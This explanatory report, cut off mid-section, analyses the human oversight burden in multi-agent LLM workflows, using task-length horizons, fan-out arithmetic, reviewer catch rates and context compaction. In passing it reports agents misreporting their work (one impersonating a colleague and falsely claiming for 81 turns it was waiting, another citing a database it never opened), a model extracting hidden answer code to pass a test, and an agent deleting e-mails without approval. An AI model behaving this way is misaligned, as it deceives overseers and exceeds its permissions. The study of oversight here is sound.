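# Human oversight burden in multi-agent LLM workflows as tasks lengthen

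## What the person does, and how the load grows with task length

An *agent* is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can use tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a way to run code. It takes a series of actions, checking the result of each, until it has finished a task. People often divide a larger job among several agents, or several runs of one model, which pass results to one another or to a person. This is called a *multi-agent workflow*.

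People in a multi-agent workflow decide what information the agents get, answer when an agent is stuck, and judge whether the result is good enough to use. The time and attention this takes is the *oversight burden*. It matters because a firm can add agents much faster than it can hire people to watch them. If checking a result takes as long as producing it by hand, the agents save no time. Checking less saves time but lets more of the agents' mistakes reach the people who rely on the work.

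In 2025 and 2026, agents moved from tasks that would take a person minutes to tasks that would take hours or days. How much of this longer work people can use depends on whether the oversight burden grows with it.

### One job, four agents and a person

Suppose a software firm wants to let customers download their invoices as a spreadsheet. One employee is responsible for the result, and a planning agent splits up the job. One worker agent writes the code that fetches invoices from the database, another builds the page with the download button, and a checking agent runs the tests and reads the code.

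Her work starts before any agent runs. She writes the request and chooses material to go with it, such as certain folders of code, the firm's rules on customer data, and perhaps an e-mail in which a customer explained what he wanted. An agent's *context* is everything it can see when it acts (instructions, files, earlier messages, and the results of its tool calls), and deciding what to include is *context selection*. If she forgets to mention that the invoices from before 2019 are in a different database, the agents won't know unless one of them happens to find out.

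The planner returns a plan, and she reads it before letting the workers start. This is already *verification*, which means finding out whether an agent's result is correct and fit for use. A plan may be correct, in that it follows her request exactly, and still be useless because the request left out something that everyone in the office knows.

Next the planner writes instructions for the two workers. A *hand-off* is when one agent passes results or instructions to another, or when an agent and a person pass them between each other. The employee takes no part in this hand-off, but context selection happens again when the planner decides which of her remarks each worker sees.

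Halfway through, one worker finds that customers use two different date formats and sends her a question. She answers it. A little later she glances at the log, sees the other worker rewriting a table that the accounts department depends on, and tells it to stop. Both are *interventions*, a person's correction, answer or new instruction while an agent is still working. (How often people at AI companies do this is a subject for "Inside OpenAI and Anthropic: more agent hours than human hours".)

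The checking agent then runs the tests, sends one defect back to a worker and passes the rest. The employee receives a *pull request*, a proposed change to a shared body of code that somebody normally reviews before merging. She reads the code, tries the button, and merges the change or sends it back. She and the checking agent each have a *catch rate*, the share of wrong results that a reviewer identifies as wrong.

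So she has supplied context once, verified twice and intervened twice, on a job the agents were supposed to do by themselves. She could skip some of this, but one recorded run illustrates the risk. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, and its only result was the renamed account. Anyone who checked on the agent during those 81 turns could have stopped the run.

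### Task length and time horizon

*Task length* is the time a skilled person would need to do a task. If the invoice job would take a programmer eight hours, it is an eight-hour task, even when the agents finish it in one hour. A *time horizon* is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% version in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

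The procedure has three steps, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It has the agent attempt every task six times. Then it fits a logistic curve, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

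p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

Here T is the task length, H is the 50% horizon (p = 1/2 when T = H), and b sets how steeply success drops as tasks lengthen. H and b determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon follows from them and is not measured separately. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says that a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon, because its better scores on those tasks flatten the curve.

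In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated in its release note for Time Horizon 1.1 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models, and it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

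The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to the set. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is somewhat longer than the 89 days and about half the original seven months.

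A supervisor can rely more on the growth rate of time horizons than on a specific estimate such as "a working week". ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a forty-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR's change of task set in January also raised its horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

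The tasks are also tidier than office work. They are self-contained, they come with clear instructions, and a program can score the answer. Task length is based on how long the work takes someone in the position of a new hire or a freelancer, so an employee who knows the code may need far less time. Models have done worse on less tidy work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers in the November update, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute sets for its employees. Naam is the most sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data that Google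 and OpenAI have published about their own staff's use of agents to put the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, against 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear requests and broken tools. These figures depend partly on what staff choose to delegate, but such a wide gap is hard to explain by those choices alone.

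METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A result like that passes an automatic check without solving the task, so somebody has to look at how the agent got it.

At a model's 50% horizon, half of the results are wrong, and nothing marks which ones. In METR's tests, a scoring program sorts them and people review the suspicious runs. In the invoice job, the employee has to sort them herself, and experience with the agent only partly helps. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks close to that length. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. The employee can check lightly if she knows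 that the agent always succeeds at a job, but she has no way to know this for a new kind of job.

The thousand or so agent runs behind one of METR's horizon estimates should take about a day. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, partly because the infrastructure breaks and partly because several people review the runs that look like cheating.

### How many agents one person can supervise

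Engineers faced this problem earlier with robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich (2003) used two quantities to estimate how many robots one operator could run at once. *Neglect tolerance* is the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction effort* is, in the simplest reading, the time the operator needs to get the robot working properly again. Each robot takes up a fraction of the operator's time equal to interaction effort divided by the sum of interaction effort and neglect tolerance. The number of robots the operator can handle, which they call fan-out, is one over that fraction.

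For agents, let U be the minutes an agent runs unattended and I the minutes of attention each task needs, for context selection, interventions and verification together. Then

N = (U + I) / I = 1 + U/I

One task takes I minutes of the employee's attention and leaves her free for U minutes, in which she can serve U/I other agents.

Nobody has good general figures for I. In its note on limits, METR says that converting horizons into a speed-up would require recording how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking. The numbers here are therefore illustrative. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so let an agent work eight times as fast as a person, which makes U one eighth of the task length. Let I be 5 minutes for a briefing plus 10% of the task length for checking. The last two columns show the results if I stays at 11 minutes regardless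 of task length.

| Task length | U | I, growing with the task | N | Work per hour of attention | N if I stays at 11 min | Work per hour of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.5 min | 11 min | 1.7 | 5.5 hours | 1.7 | 5.5 hours |
| 8 hours | 60 min | 53 min | 2.1 | 9.1 hours | 6.5 | 44 hours |
| 40 hours | 300 min | 245 min | 2.2 | 9.8 hours | 28 | 218 hours |

When checking time grows with task length, N barely changes. For very long tasks the 5-minute briefing becomes negligible, U/I approaches 12.5%/10%, or 1.25, and N never exceeds 2.25. One employee can then oversee two agents, whether they work on afternoon jobs or month-long projects. If checking time stays flat instead, she can oversee six agents on eight-hour tasks and more than two dozen on forty-hour tasks. How many agents she can oversee on long tasks therefore depends on whether checking time grows as fast as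 task length.

The "work per hour of attention" columns show T/I, task length divided by attention, which is the quantity a firm would care about. It doesn't depend on the agents' speed. If the agents become ten times faster, U shrinks to a tenth, so the employee can keep fewer of them busy, but each one finishes sooner. Once her attention is the limiting factor, the total work she can get through stays the same.

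These columns are also calculated as if every result were a success. Suppose instead that the agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of eight-hour tasks, that the employee spots every failure, and that failures are worthless. If checking time grows with task length, an hour of her attention then yields 4.4 hours of good work on the one-hour tasks and 4.5 on the eight-hour tasks, so she gains almost nothing from the longer tasks.

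Checking time may grow with task length or stay flat. A longer task usually leaves more to read, so a reviewer who reads all of it will need longer. But if she trusts an automated test suite to do the checking, a large change takes her the same few minutes as a small one. Writing the instructions also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator may spend so long writing a full logical description of the behaviour she wants from a robot that she ends up worse off, even if the robot then runs alone for a long time. Similarly, an employee who gives an agent a long task may spend as much time on the specification as she saves by not intervening.

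U can also be misleading, because an agent that runs unattended for an hour may not make progress for the whole hour. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that moves quickly toward its target but is heading into a dead end. The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner is an example from office work. Human operators often noticed such problems before the robot detected them and intervened early. They also intervened sooner when they trusted the robot less, so U depends on the person as well as the machine.

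The formula can be rearranged to estimate I from U and N, as I = U/(N − 1). If agents run for 30 minutes at a stretch and a person manages to keep four of them busy, each task takes about 10 minutes of her attention. Olsen and Wood (2004) did this for robots in *Fan-out*, computing the interaction effort from measurements of how long the robots stayed active and how many a person could run.

#### What switching and queues add

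Olsen and Goodrich thought it unrealistic to assume, as we have so far, that I is the same whether the employee looks after one agent or ten. With several robots, the operator has to choose which to serve next, and after each switch she has to work out what the new robot is doing and why it stopped. They expected this effort to regain context to grow with the number of robots, and called it probably the largest contributor to an upper limit on fan-out, regardless of what the robots can do.

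If each further agent adds 2 minutes of reorientation to every visit, N falls from 6.5 to 4.4 in the favourable case of eight-hour tasks with 11 minutes of attention each. Software can choose which agent she attends to next, with some risk. Olsen and Goodrich mention an alarm that always points to the robot making the least progress. If that robot has a broken wheel, the operator will keep returning to it when she ought to abandon it.

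N = 1 + U/I is exact only if the agents finish neatly one after another. Real agents finish at irregular moments, sometimes three at once and then none for half an hour, so results have to wait. The standard queueing formula for one repairer looking after several machines covers this situation, assuming that running and checking times vary randomly (exponentially) around their averages. With six agents, an average run of 60 minutes and an average check of 11, the employee is busy 77% of the time, and each result waits about 14 minutes before she gets to it. With ten agents, she is busy 97% of the time and each result waits 42 minutes. The four extra agents raise her output by a quarter but triple the delay, which a manager who tracks only how busy she is would miss.

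In the invoice workflow, the agents depend on one another, so a delay in reviewing the plan holds up all four. While the plan waits 42 minutes in the employee's queue, the planner, both workers and the checking agent are idle. The queueing formula leaves out this effect because it assumes independent tasks, as Crandall and Cummings (2007) did in their study of one operator supervising several robots.

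METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. A long task, as METR uses the term, is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair uncovers the next fault. If the invoice job splits cleanly, each agent gets a short task with a good chance of success, and the employee gets several small results to check. Otherwise, dividing it creates hand-offs where information is lost.

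### What gets past the reviewer

An employee can always raise N by checking less carefully. What that costs takes a little arithmetic. Let p be the agent's success rate and d the reviewer's catch rate, and assume for the moment that she never rejects a correct result. All the correct results go through, a share p of the total. Of the wrong ones, 1 − p, she misses a fraction 1 − d. The share of accepted results that are correct is

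p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

An agent with p = 0.8 gets 80 of 100 results right, and a reviewer with d = 0.9 catches 18 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the 82 results she accepts, 80 are correct, or 97.6%. If a better agent with p = 0.9 replaces it and the reviewer relaxes until d = 0.3, she catches only 3 of the 10 wrong results, so seven get through instead of two. Of the 97 results she accepts, 90 are correct, or 92.8%.

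For the better agent to match the old result, the reviewer's catch rate would have to stay above 77.5%, which leaves room for only a small drop. There are two reasons to expect the rate to fall. When mistakes become rare, she reviews long runs of good work, and the mistakes that remain are likely to be less obvious. The section "Experiments in which people check an agent's work" covers how well people do in practice.

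At the 50% horizon (p = 0.5), the accuracy of accepted results depends almost entirely on how many wrong results the person catches. If she catches 90% of them, 91% of the results she accepts are correct. If she catches half, 67% are correct. To reach the 97.6% in the example above, she would have to catch 39 of every 40 wrong results.

False rejections barely change the quality of the accepted results, but they have a larger effect on the reviewer's workload. If the reviewer with d = 0.9 also rejects a tenth of the correct results, 97.3% of what she accepts is still correct. But out of every hundred results, she sends back eight correct ones to be redone, and then has to check them again.

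#### Does a checking agent help?

In the invoice workflow, a checking agent reviews the work before the employee does, but it will catch fewer errors than its catch rate implies if it tends to miss the same errors as the workers. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, account for this by multiplying the checker's catch rate by one minus its dependence on the agent that produced the work. For example, a checker that would catch 80% of an independent agent's errors catches only 40% of the errors from a worker built on the same model if its dependence on that worker is one half.

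That is still a gain if the employee reads as carefully as before. Suppose she catches 90% of errors alone, so 10% get past her. If the checking agent reviews the work first, only 6% get past both, assuming the errors it misses are no harder for her to catch than others. But if the words "checks passed" make her skim and her own catch rate drops to 80%, 12% get past both, which is more than she would miss without the checking agent.

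Evidence on how agents check one another is limited and not encouraging. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find where the error entered and whether anything in the log contradicted it. In 72% of the runs, contrary evidence appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but the response never removed the error. The sample includes only failures, so it excludes any runs in which a checking agent prevented one. The annotation was also done by a language model, Claude, with one instance per run. Wang and colleagues could compare its judgement with human labels for 88 of the runs. In 37 of these, Claude placed the origin of the error earlier than the step the human labellers had called decisive, which is at least compatible with a search for the earliest cause.

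In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the lead agent, and the surrounding software then sent a final answer that no agent had written. Finding this did not require an annotator, but a reviewer who sees only the final answer cannot tell it from a mistake by an agent.

### Checks along the way, or one at the end

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step goes right 99% of the time, and one bad step spoils the result. Without review, the job succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). The employee can review the work after every ten steps or once at the end. Assume first that every error she catches is repaired correctly.

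A block of ten steps has a 90.4% chance of being free of errors. If the reviewer catches 80% of faulty blocks, each block has a 98.1% chance of ending up right, and all ten have an 82% chance. With a single check at the end and the same catch rate, 37% of jobs are already right and the reviewer catches 80% of the remaining 63%, so 87% end up right. The single check does better because one catch is enough to send the whole job back for correction, whereas a job with errors in three different blocks needs three separate catches under the ten-check scheme.

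But someone who catches 80% of errors over ten steps will probably catch a smaller share over a hundred. If her catch rate at the end is 50%, the final figure is 68%. The two schemes break even when her catch rate at the end is 72%, so the choice depends partly on how much her attention declines over a long output.

It turns as well on that convenient word "repaired". Often nobody can patch a faulty result, and the agent does the stretch again, with the same 1% risk at each step, until the reviewer accepts it. The formula for accepted results then applies to each block, or to the whole job:

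| | Ten checks, catch rate 0.8 | Final check, catch rate 0.8 | Final check, catch rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end, errors repaired | 82% | 87% | 68% |
| Correct at the end, work redone until accepted | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| Steps run on average when work is redone | 108 | 203 | 146 |

With redoing, the ten checks come out ahead even at equal catch rates, and the agents run about half as many steps. (The careless final check costs fewer steps than the careful one only because it lets more bad work through.)

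If the employee sends work back until she is satisfied, the ten checks take her about as long in total as reviewing only at the end. By the earlier rule of 5 minutes plus 10%, one review of an eight-hour job takes 53 minutes, and ten reviews of 48-minute pieces take 98. But she reviews the whole job about twice on average if she waits for the end, which takes 108 minutes, while checking as she goes takes 106 because she reviews hardly any piece twice.

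She can probably do better than spacing her checks equally. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. An early check is therefore more likely to find an error than these calculations assume, and it saves more work when it does. However, most of these runs were short, at some tens of steps or fewer, and a person cannot always detect an error soon after it enters.

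The steady 99% is also optimistic, because an agent that carries its whole history has more context to handle at each step. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with numbers they chose to be plausible and did not measure. In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step, and its failure rate rises from about 1% per step at the start to 5% by the twenty-second transaction and 19% by the hundredth. A single agent would complete a hundred transactions without error about once in 50,000 attempts. Twenty agents in relay, each doing five steps and passing on a short summary, would do so 16% of the time, even with a 2% loss at every hand-off. A hand-off is also a natural place for a person to check the work, because the summary is short and the next agent will treat its contents as true.

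## Choosing what each agent is told

An agent's context has to fit within the model's *context window*, the most text the model can read at once. Some windows now hold a million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), but an agent that works for hours can fill even those. The software that runs the agent then has the model summarize the history and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model.

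In the invoice job, each worker therefore also selects context whenever it summarises its own history. The employee controls only what goes into her request, but she is also responsible for the results of what the planner and workers leave out.

### Why not tell every agent everything?

Accuracy often falls well before the context window is full. *CORVUS* (2026) cites findings that models underuse material in the middle of a long prompt, and that longer input can reduce accuracy even when the model has retrieved the right passage. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave agents the same task in increasingly large environments. Performance generally fell as the environments grew, but managing the context better raised success rates substantially.

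Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, attributes the decline in success to the number of steps rather than the length of the history. Nine models carried out chains of 2 to 32 operations, such as keeping track of several account balances. As chains grew longer, success fell faster when software trimmed the history to a short carried-over state than when the agent kept everything. Mittal concludes that cutting context to save money is likely to backfire. But 32 short operations produce little text, and several of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that trimming is harmful than that a very long history is harmless.

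### What summaries leave out

*KVMem* (2026) argues that no summary is safe, because two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later step depends on something that differs between them, the model cannot recover it from the summary, so whoever writes the summary would have to know in advance what later steps will need. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact figures and exceptions to general rules tend to be lost first, because summarising tends to preserve broad patterns. Facts can also be lost when a summary is badly timed. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web-research task in which the software summarised the agent's context at fixed intervals. One summary interrupted a line of reasoning and dropped four facts the agent had already verified, so the model had to guess.

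Summaries also lose instructions. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion and adds "Don't act until I tell you to". The agent complies at first, but compaction then drops the condition and restates the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten e-mails without approval.

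This gets worse as a run goes on. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tracked three rules through repeated compactions and found that about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

### When splitting the work helps

One way to keep contexts short is to give each agent only part of the job, but hand-offs lose information. Anchan and Sen, whose ledger example appeared above, modeled this trade-off.

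A job is a chain of L steps and succeeds only if every step does. The task statement takes up c₀ tokens, and each step adds k more. The chance that a step fails, ε, depends on c, the number of tokens the agent has in its context. Since success probabilities multiply, Anchan and Sen use a logarithm, which adds up over the steps:

g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c))

For small ε, g is almost the same number, so a g of 0.02 means a failure chance of about 2%.

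A single agent carries its whole history, so at step t it reads c₀ + kt tokens. The alternative is for a new agent to take over at every step, starting from the task statement and a summary of s tokens. The extra loss that the single agent suffers at step t is the *attention tax*:

a(t) = g(c₀ + kt) − g(c₀ + s + k)

Each hand-off has its own cost, the *hand-off tax* h. This is the loss from working with a summary instead of the full history, once the benefit of the shorter context has been set aside. Splitting the job wins when

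a(2) + a(3) + … + a(L) > (L − 1)h

Splitting a task between agents improves results beyond some context length if accuracy keeps falling as context grows. If accuracy does not fall, every hand-off makes results worse with no benefit in return.

In the ledger example, the task statement is 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, the summary is 300, h is 0.02 and g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c. At the fifth transaction, the attention tax is 0.0065, about a third of what a hand-off costs. At the fiftieth, the single agent reads 21,000 tokens and a new agent would read 1,700. The attention tax is then about 0.097, nearly five times the hand-off tax. Individual hand-offs begin to pay at the twelfth transaction, but the earlier ones were losses, and the relay only overtakes the single agent on ledgers of 22 transactions or more. These numbers give the following chances of an error-free ledger:

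| Transactions | One agent throughout | New agent every transaction | New agent every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

Five transactions per agent works better than one because the job incurs the hand-off overhead a fifth as often. For long jobs, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/λk), where λ is the rise in g per token. Here that is 4.5 transactions. The same trade-off may explain Mittal's result, since on a short chain carrying the history adds little overhead and trimming it mostly loses information.

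Anchan and Sen also ran a version of the ledger task on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Some transactions released a hold or reversed a payment from up to twelve steps earlier and gave only its reference number, so the agent needed the original amount. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. On ledgers of 20 transactions, it reached the right final balance 49% of the time, against 64% for agents that handed over every five transactions. At 50 transactions, the figures were 4% and 18%, and at 100 they were 0% and 10%. Their model had correctly predicted that handing over would do better at all three lengths. It also predicted that the advantage would begin at ten transactions, but the experiment didn't test ledgers shorter than 20.

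The hand-off notes in this experiment were unusually good. Anchan and Sen told each outgoing agent to write down the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. Because they had designed the ledgers, they knew that no transaction referred back more than twelve steps and that the note therefore covered everything the next agent could need. An employee who splits up a real job seldom knows what the later steps will depend on, so her hand-offs will probably work less well.

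A pilot with the same model suggests that, as the context grows, the model starts missing formatting instructions before it makes more mistakes on the task itself. The model solved arithmetic problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and its error rate stayed around 5%. It was also told to end with a line giving the answer in a set form. It never omitted that line when the context was short, but omitted it a quarter of the time when the context was longest. In 47 of the 51 responses that omitted the line, the number was still right. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would help, but they did not test this.

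### Six workflows against a single agent

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six published multi-agent designs with a single agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the same scoring for all of them. Each system answered 3,302 questions three times, drawn from ten benchmarks covering mathematics, reading, programming, following instructions and finding information. Each also answered the 165 questions in GAIA once, which require web searches and reading files.

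| Workflow | How it works | Accuracy, ten benchmarks | Tokens per question, ten benchmarks | Accuracy, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent with tools | 76.7% | 23,700 | 37.6% |
| EvoAgent | Tries variants of an agent's instructions and merges the answers | 79.7% | 30,000 | 36.4% |
| ChatEval | Three "experts" discuss the question | 74.9% | 103,000 | 38.2% |
| LLM-Debate | Two identical agents debate and an aggregator decides | 74.7% | 33,000 | 37.0% |
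| Jarvis | A controller plans subtasks and assigns them | 69.3% | 8,700 | 46.7% |
| CAMEL | One agent plays the user and instructs another | 68.6% | 7,700 | 39.4% |
| AutoGen | One agent answers and a critic comments | 67.9% | 11,600 | 35.8% |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent on the ten benchmarks, using 1.27 times as many tokens. ChatEval used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent and did slightly worse overall, although it scored higher on following instructions (85% against 63%).

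The model above would predict little gain here. Most of the ten benchmarks consist of self-contained questions, so there is little context to divide among agents, and most of the designs have every agent work on the whole question. Only Jarvis was built to divide a question up, and it did best on GAIA, where there is more to read. I would not rely on that result, though, because Jarvis's logs show only one model call per question, and when Fu and colleagues repeated GAIA with another model, Qwen3-32B, the single agent beat all six designs.

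Passing answers between agents can also introduce errors. Fu and colleagues looked at 371 school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run. The first expert was right on 350 of them, but the final output was right on only 320. The discussion turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 6 wrong ones. In one problem, somebody has 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges and eats 2 pieces of fruit. The first expert and the last one to speak both gave the correct answer of 12, but the system's final answer was 10.

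They also traced one GAIA question through two systems. The task is to identify a book from clues about a television show, a restaurant and two award winners. EvoAgent dropped the condition about the award winners while following the other clues, and its answer did not satisfy the question. The other system was a team of agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also running on GPT-4.1. Its subtasks kept the award-winner condition attached to the book, the agents exchanged evidence and consulted saved files, and a verifier checked the result before the team gave the correct answer.

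The Claude Code team scored 66.7% on GAIA overall, but it ran on different software with different limits, so its way of passing on information may not be the reason. Another of its traces is less reassuring. The question was how many non-native crocodiles people had found in Florida between 2000 and 2020, according to a government database. The solver reported 11 "according to" the database, though the trace shows no lookup. The verifier confirmed that 11 was a number in the right format and that the reasoning was consistent, then passed it on. The answer happened to be right. (The trace may be incomplete, but a person reading these messages could not tell whether any agent had opened the database.)

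### Do standing instructions help?

To avoid repeating themselves, many teams write instructions once in a file such as AGENTS.md, stored alongside the code. The file explains how the project is organised, which tools to use and which rules to follow. The agent's software loads it automatically.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written an instruction file for agents. Each agent attempted each task with no file, with a model-written file, and with the developers' file, and tests checked whether the code worked. The developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average (p = 0.21) and the model-written files lowered it by 2% (p = 0.37), but neither effect was statistically significant. Compared directly, the developers' files did better than the model-written ones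 (p = 0.038). On 300 tasks from well-known projects, model-written files again made no clear difference. Model-written files added 20% or more to the cost of a run and the developers' files added up to 19%, partly because the agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Most of the files included an overview of the project's folders, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

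Two features of the experiment limit how well it applies to the employee's job. Another model, which could see the correct solutions, had already written detailed specifications for the 138 tasks, so the agents needed little further briefing. The tests also check only what the code does, so an agent that ignored the firm's rules on customer data could pass all of them. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend reserving the files for requirements like these when the project doesn't state them elsewhere.

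### Can agents find their own context?

If agents find the right code as quickly without a map, perhaps people should stop selecting context and let the agents search. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) offers some support for this. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex attempted up to 17 real programming tasks with no guidance, with the full AGENTS.md always provided, or with reference pages to consult as needed. Claude Code succeeded on 53%, 56% and 56% of its attempts, respectively, and Codex on 59%, 57% and 53%. With so few tasks, the study would have missed a 30-point difference over 40% of the time. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative. In one, the agent built the whole optimisation that the task called for but introduced a bug that no fact about the project would have prevented.

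Guidance changed how Claude Code worked on one project, where AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. The agent ran the full suite 3.7 times per attempt without the warning, 2.4 times with AGENTS.md, and 1.7 times with the reference pages. It finished about a quarter sooner with either form of guidance. The result covers only five tasks, but the warning is a good example of a fact that takes little effort to write down and would take an agent a long time to discover.

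*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* also supports the view up to a point. Models with million-token windows scored almost the same on its tasks when they were forced to compact at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. An agent that has lost a detail of the code can usually reopen the file. But in records of real sessions between people and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Many of those instructions existed only in the conversation. Searching the mailbox, for example, would not have recovered the e-mail agent's instruction "Don't act until I tell you to". Saving the full history to a file before each compaction did not consistently improve on an ordinary summary, perhaps because an agent won't search the file without some sign that something is missing.

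Agents can take over much of the work of choosing files, but the employee still has to supply the constraints. If she has to restate them after every compaction, this work grows with the length of the run. Researchers have the same problem in long sessions (see "Researchers who direct several agents"), and it takes up part of the time that Anthropic's staff spend managing agents (see "Inside OpenAI and Anthropic: more agent hours than human hours"). Software could let her state the constraints just once. Khatri's setup added AGENTS.md to Claude Code's context again at every turn, and *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a tool that extracts constraints from the conversation and stores them separately from the summary.

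Neither remedy helps with a fact that nobody supplied. The employee writes her request before she knows what will matter. Pasting in everything she has is not a good solution, because with the ledger example's numbers, an extra 1,000 tokens in the task statement cuts the chance of completing a twenty-step job by about a tenth. If she forgets to mention the separate database of invoices from before 2019, the log will show no error, and the tests will pass unless one of them uses an old invoice. Her best chance to notice the omission is when she reads the plan, since seeing only one database listed may remind her of the other.

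## Experiments in which people check an agent's work

The examples so far have mostly assumed that a reviewer catches 80% or 90% of an agent's mistakes. In experiments people do much worse, even on tasks that take a few minutes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who judged an agent's answers to questions caught 54% of the wrong ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people used a coding agent whose defects passed the automatic tests, and fixed 39% of those defects. If an agent is right 80% of the time, a catch rate of 54% would leave about one in ten accepted results wrong.

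### What people miss in a full record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that browses the web, runs code and handles files. As it works, it records its planned steps, each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and regular screenshots of the browser. Users can edit the plan or take over the browser, and must approve any action that cannot be undone.

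Participants in the first study had the agent run three tasks at once: put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Among runs that didn't hit technical problems or run out of time, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes in 5 of 10, and the aquarium savings in 10 of 12.

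Most of the errors were small. In six aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log.

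Participants let some errors through even though they noticed them. One saw that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was enough. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and trusted the result anyway. Several changed what they wanted during a task, for example by adding dishes after seeing the menu. This makes checking hard to automate, because a program that compares the result with the original request may be checking for something the person no longer wants.

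Participants wanted to do other work while the agent ran, which is how an employee would have to use it to save any time. But they found the record long, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after a break.

### Three shorter versions

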